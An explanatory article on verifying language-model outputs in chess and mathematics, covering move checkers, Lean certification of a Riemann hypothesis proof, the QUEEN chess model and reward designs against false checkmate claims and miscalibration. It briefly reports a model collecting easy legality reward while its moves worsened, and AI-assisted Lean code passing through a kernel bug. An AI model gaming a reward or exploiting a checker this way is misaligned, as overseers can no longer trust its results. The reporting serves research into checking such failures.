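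The researchers tried this on 145 text games, after removing any lists of legal moves from the prompts. Chess was one of the hardest and took 64 revisions. In fresh test games, the finished code produced only legal moves in all 145. (The score counts only whether the moves that got through were legal. Code that wrongly rejected every *en passant* capture could therefore still score 100%.)

During play, Flash proposes a move, the code checks it, and Flash tries again with a warning if the move is illegal. Across 16 two-player games, this combination won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. The comparison is a little unfair to Pro, which played without the code and may have lost some matches by making illegal moves. Against Flash without the code, the combination won 64.8%.

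The researchers also had Flash write code that chooses moves without using a language model during the game. On 16 one-player games, this code earned an average reward of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2 at high effort. They didn't try this on two-player games, where the code would also have to anticipate an opponent.

Each game needs its own code, so code that validates chess moves won't work for checkers. But the procedure for writing the code worked on every game tested, which is good evidence that illegal moves can be fixed wherever a model can practise against the real rules.

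A chess engine can choose good moves as well as check that moves are legal. When its tools included Stockfish, GPT-5.4 caught every bad move in the test by Hebbar and colleagues but still made some false claims. A solver finds the whole answer to an ordinary Sudoku, so the language model has little to do except present it.

### The Riemann hypothesis in Lean

Some checkers can determine whether a whole answer is right. Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs, has a core program called the kernel, which is designed to accept a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by the rules of logic. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes this as checking a proof exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics. Mathematicians have checked proofs of the four-colour theorem, Fermat's Last Theorem and other theorems this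 way.

Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean code. (The hypothesis says where a particular function, the zeta function, equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread.) Nobody could read that much in a day, but Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on 21 November, after checking four things:

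1. The statement is right. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained the Riemann hypothesis, and experts had vetted the wording.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and got the same output file.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with the one in Mathlib.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked on an exported copy that contained only the proof, so malicious code in the original files couldn't interfere.

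Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that all 8,322 Mathlib files matched the official ones byte for byte. Without such checks, a proof could depend on an extra assumption or an altered definition.

Mathematicians don't have to trust the model at all when the checker is this complete. Claude may have made any number of false steps while looking for the proof, but the final theorem could not depend on any of them. A chess program that checks only the move, by contrast, doesn't catch the invented bishop.

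### What a proof checker can miss

Lean checks the formal proof but not the written explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *NAVIER–STOKES LOST IN TRANSLATION*, point out that a model translating a written proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning until the code compiles. The Lean theorem is then proved, but the written argument may still be wrong. They found a mismatch between the two in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They also show that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics. That is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict how often real translations go wrong.

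A valid formal proof can also be hard to understand. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the Lean code independently and found no errors. His draft guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still depends on thirteen hypotheses it doesn't prove.

A proof can be valid but prove the wrong thing, so Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends testing AI-written Lean code before relying on it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code, and a month later nobody had systematically run those tests. Lean code is still evidence in a paper's favor, since three of the papers were retracted over a sign error and none of the three had Lean code.

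The checker can also have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about a simple rule for generating numbers, and Lean accepted it. Lean's creator, de Moura, reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the code exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel. It also got past an outdated version of nanoda, a separately written checker, because of an unrelated bug in nanoda. De Moura reports that a fix followed within an hour of the bug report.

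Using several checkers makes such an accident much less likely. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof. Sutherland and Rubinstein both also used the checker nanoda.

This kind of checking can work for any question that people can state exactly, such as whether a position contains a mate in one.

### A chess network inside a language model

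Bhaskar and colleagues built chess knowledge into a language model. Their model, QUEEN (October 2026), joins two existing networks. The first, from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, turns a position into 64 lists of numbers, one for each square, and can play at a near-superhuman level without searching ahead. The second is SmolLM3, a small general-purpose language model with little or no chess training. New layers between the two let SmolLM3 use the chess network's numbers for every token it writes.

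The researchers first trained the connecting layers on questions whose answers a program could check. The early questions were about where the pieces stand and which moves are legal, and the later ones covered the same things for positions up to eight moves ahead. On new examples, the model correctly answered 99.97% of the easiest questions and 96.1% of the hardest.

GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote sample explanations for 15,000 positions, and the researchers kept the 8,602 whose recommended move was legal and not a mistake. Training on those gave a model rated 1782. It went through seven rounds of improvement, each of which worked roughly like this:

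1. The model names three promising moves in a position and explains the position that follows each of them.
2. If one of those explanations recommends a mistake, according to Stockfish, the process starts again from that later position.
3. Another language model merges the three explanations into one for the starting position.
4. The researchers compare the merged explanation's main line with the model's original one. If its move is worse at the first point where they differ, they discard the merged explanation.
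5. The model trains on the explanations that survive, between 150,000 and 285,000 in each round.

The model gives a better explanation when it looks a move ahead, and training then teaches it to give that explanation without looking ahead. The ratings after each round were 2024, 2187, 2346, 2539, 2434, 2559 and 2697. The dip in the fifth round may be noise, since each rating comes from only 32 games.

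The table compares QUEEN with general-purpose models at high reasoning effort. The middle columns show how often the first move, and then the whole predicted line, contained no mistake on 1,000 tactical puzzles:

| Model | Rating | First move sound | Whole line sound | Conceptual coherence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QUEEN | 2697 | 91.6% | 68.8% | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 3.30 |
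| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 | 81.9% | 65.1% | 3.61 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 2.94 |

QUEEN is far better than Gemini at choosing a move, but its lead nearly disappears over a whole line. When QUEEN's first move was sound, the rest of its line was also sound in 75% of cases, compared with 81% for Gemini. This may be because the chess network reads only the current position, so the language model has less help following later positions. The models' lines may also differ in length.

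The chess network is essential, since knowing where the pieces are clearly wasn't enough for such a small model. The researchers trained a version that received a complete written list of the pieces instead. Before the seven rounds began, this version made sound first moves on 9.7% of the puzzles, compared with 73.9% for the version with the network, and its rating was 514, compared with 1782. A small chess model that lost every game was also rated 514, so that rating probably just means "too weak to measure". Keeping the network but skipping the training questions was just as bad, with 1.3% of first moves sound.

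### Strong moves with weak explanations

Conceptual coherence covers whether an explanation uses ideas such as forks and pins correctly, describes the purpose of each move accurately and avoids hallucinations. QUEEN scored lower on this than Luna, which is rated 875 points below it. Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that false descriptions of these patterns survive when the explanations are merged. This is plausible because Stockfish filters the training data by move quality, so an explanation with a good line could pass even if it describes a fork that doesn't exist.

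GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and gave its own explanations the highest score, so the exact gaps between scores may be unreliable. QUEEN's low score is more credible, because the same judge gave QUEEN the same rating as Sol on whether its analysis considered the right alternatives.

The researchers also checked whether QUEEN simply copies the chess network's preferred move and attaches an explanation. In 1,000 positions with at least five nearly equal moves, QUEEN chose a different move from the network's 53.8% of the time. This is only weak evidence that the explanation influences the choice, because a tiny disturbance could change the move in such positions.

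QUEEN can start without a frontier model. A version whose first explanations were generated from templates and engine analysis reached 2497 after three rounds, compared with 2346 for the original.

Bhaskar and colleagues suggest using the same design in other games, robotics and computer use, but they tested it only on chess. Each new field would need its own expert network and a way to judge the results. Improving a model's chess this way doesn't necessarily make it better at Sudoku.

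### Reinforcement learning on chess

In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how well small language models with no built-in chess network could learn chess from rewards. They trained three open models on 19,200 puzzle positions. One reward gave a move a point only if it matched the solution. The other was the chance of winning after the move, as estimated by a separate chess network, so a move with a 67% chance earned 0.67.

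The graded reward usually worked better than the all-or-nothing one, which produced no progress in two of the three models. A weak model rarely finds the solution, so the all-or-nothing reward gives it few successes to learn from.

Even with graded rewards, the models levelled off at solving 25% to 30% of the test puzzles, while chess programs rated 1800 solve 66.5%. Training two of the models on 1,000 examples of o3's chess reasoning beforehand made their analysis look more thorough but didn't raise the percentage they eventually solved. The models also learned nothing useful unless the prompt listed the legal moves.

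Hwang and colleagues think the models lacked basic chess knowledge that training with rewards alone couldn't teach. Before this training, none of the models ever gave the correct FEN line after a sequence of one to five moves. The researchers' explanation is plausible, but the training was also short, at 150 steps of 128 positions, enough to cover each position about once.

Later work supports the idea that knowledge has to come first. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* trained a similar model on about 120 million tokens of chess material before reinforcement learning. The model then outscored the much larger gpt-oss-120b on several chess benchmarks. It still did poorly in full games against o3, possibly because the training included few openings. As described earlier, this kind of training can also leave a model's written reasoning disconnected from its moves.

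### Fewer false checkmates

A reward can discourage a particular false claim. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) first trained Qwen3-14B to imitate about 12,000 chess explanations. The model learned the format perfectly, but in 100 test positions it gave only 38 legal moves and falsely declared checkmate 28 times.

Kshirsagar then used reinforcement learning with a reward in which legality came first:

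$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{illegal move, unreadable answer or false checkmate claim} \\ e^{-c/120} & \text{any other legal move} \end{cases}$$

Here *c* is the number of centipawns the move lost compared with Stockfish's choice, so the best move earned 1 and a move that lost 120 centipawns earned about 0.37. Correctly recognising a checkmate also earned 1. An earlier reward added points for legality to points for quality, and the model earned the easy legality points while its moves got worse.

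| Training | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | False checkmate claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38 | 9 | 28 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 52 | 10 | 0 |
| Silent reasoning | 48 | 10 | 19 |
| Silent reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 61 | 9 | 0 |

(In silent reasoning, the model passes internal numbers from step to step instead of writing out part of its analysis.)

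Before reinforcement learning, the silent-reasoning model repeated nearly the same sentences in its false declarations about unrelated boards, such as the claim that a rook trapped the king "with no escape or defense".

The false claims of checkmate disappeared in both versions, but the moves didn't get stronger. The best model made 23 more legal moves than the imitation-only one but picked Stockfish's first choice no more often. Some of the gain may have come just from the model trying a move in positions where it used to say the game was over.

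The reward explicitly penalises false claims of checkmate, although Kshirsagar describes their disappearance as a side effect, on the grounds that no part of the reward targets them separately. None of the 100 test positions was a checkmate, so a model that never announced checkmate would have scored just as well. In a larger run on 1,000 positions, the best model made five false claims, so the true rate is low but probably not zero.

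Like Hwang and colleagues, Kshirsagar tested only chess. The reward could also fail to reduce other false claims, because it doesn't check whether the pieces mentioned in the explanation are on the board.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

An agreement check can make a model withhold doubtful answers without any training, but it doesn't teach the model to state its confidence accurately. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put that goal into the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1, and earns

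$$R = y - (q-y)^2$$

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score for that answer. A wrong move stated with 90% confidence earns −0.81, and the same move stated with 10% confidence earns −0.01. With an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, both would earn 0.

If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

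The model's expected reward is highest when its stated confidence, *q*, equals its true chance of being right, *p*. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with *p*, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For example, a model that is 60% sure of rook to e8 and 30% sure of king to f2 has an expected reward of 0.36 for the rook move and 0.09 for the king move.

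Some other scoring rules would encourage the model to give wrong answers on purpose. The logarithmic score, for example, also rewards honest confidence, but its expected penalty at 60% confidence is 0.67, so the rook move would earn an average of −0.07. The model could do better by giving a move it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B either on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs or on mathematics. They compared the result with ordinary reinforcement learning:

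| Test | Accuracy, ordinary reward | Accuracy, calibration reward | ECE, ordinary reward | ECE, calibration reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-paragraph questions | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Other tasks, same model | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Other tasks, same model | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

The calibration reward greatly reduced the calibration error on the tasks used for training, with almost no loss of accuracy, but about half of the error remained on other tasks. The model could still give high confidence to two contradictory answers in separate attempts at the same question.

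Training with the calibration reward reduced error more than asking the model to think about its uncertainty. On the multi-paragraph questions, the ordinarily trained model's error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34 when it was told to analyse its doubts before stating its confidence. The model trained with the calibration reward reached 0.09 even without that analysis.

*RL-ARC* (2026) builds on this reward by combining it with the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as its answer.

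Damani and colleagues didn't test chess, although an engine could easily mark moves right or wrong. The reward probably wouldn't make a weak player strong. A model that tracks the board poorly could get more reward just by labelling its moves as probably wrong. It would still lose its games, but a student taking its advice would know when to check the move.
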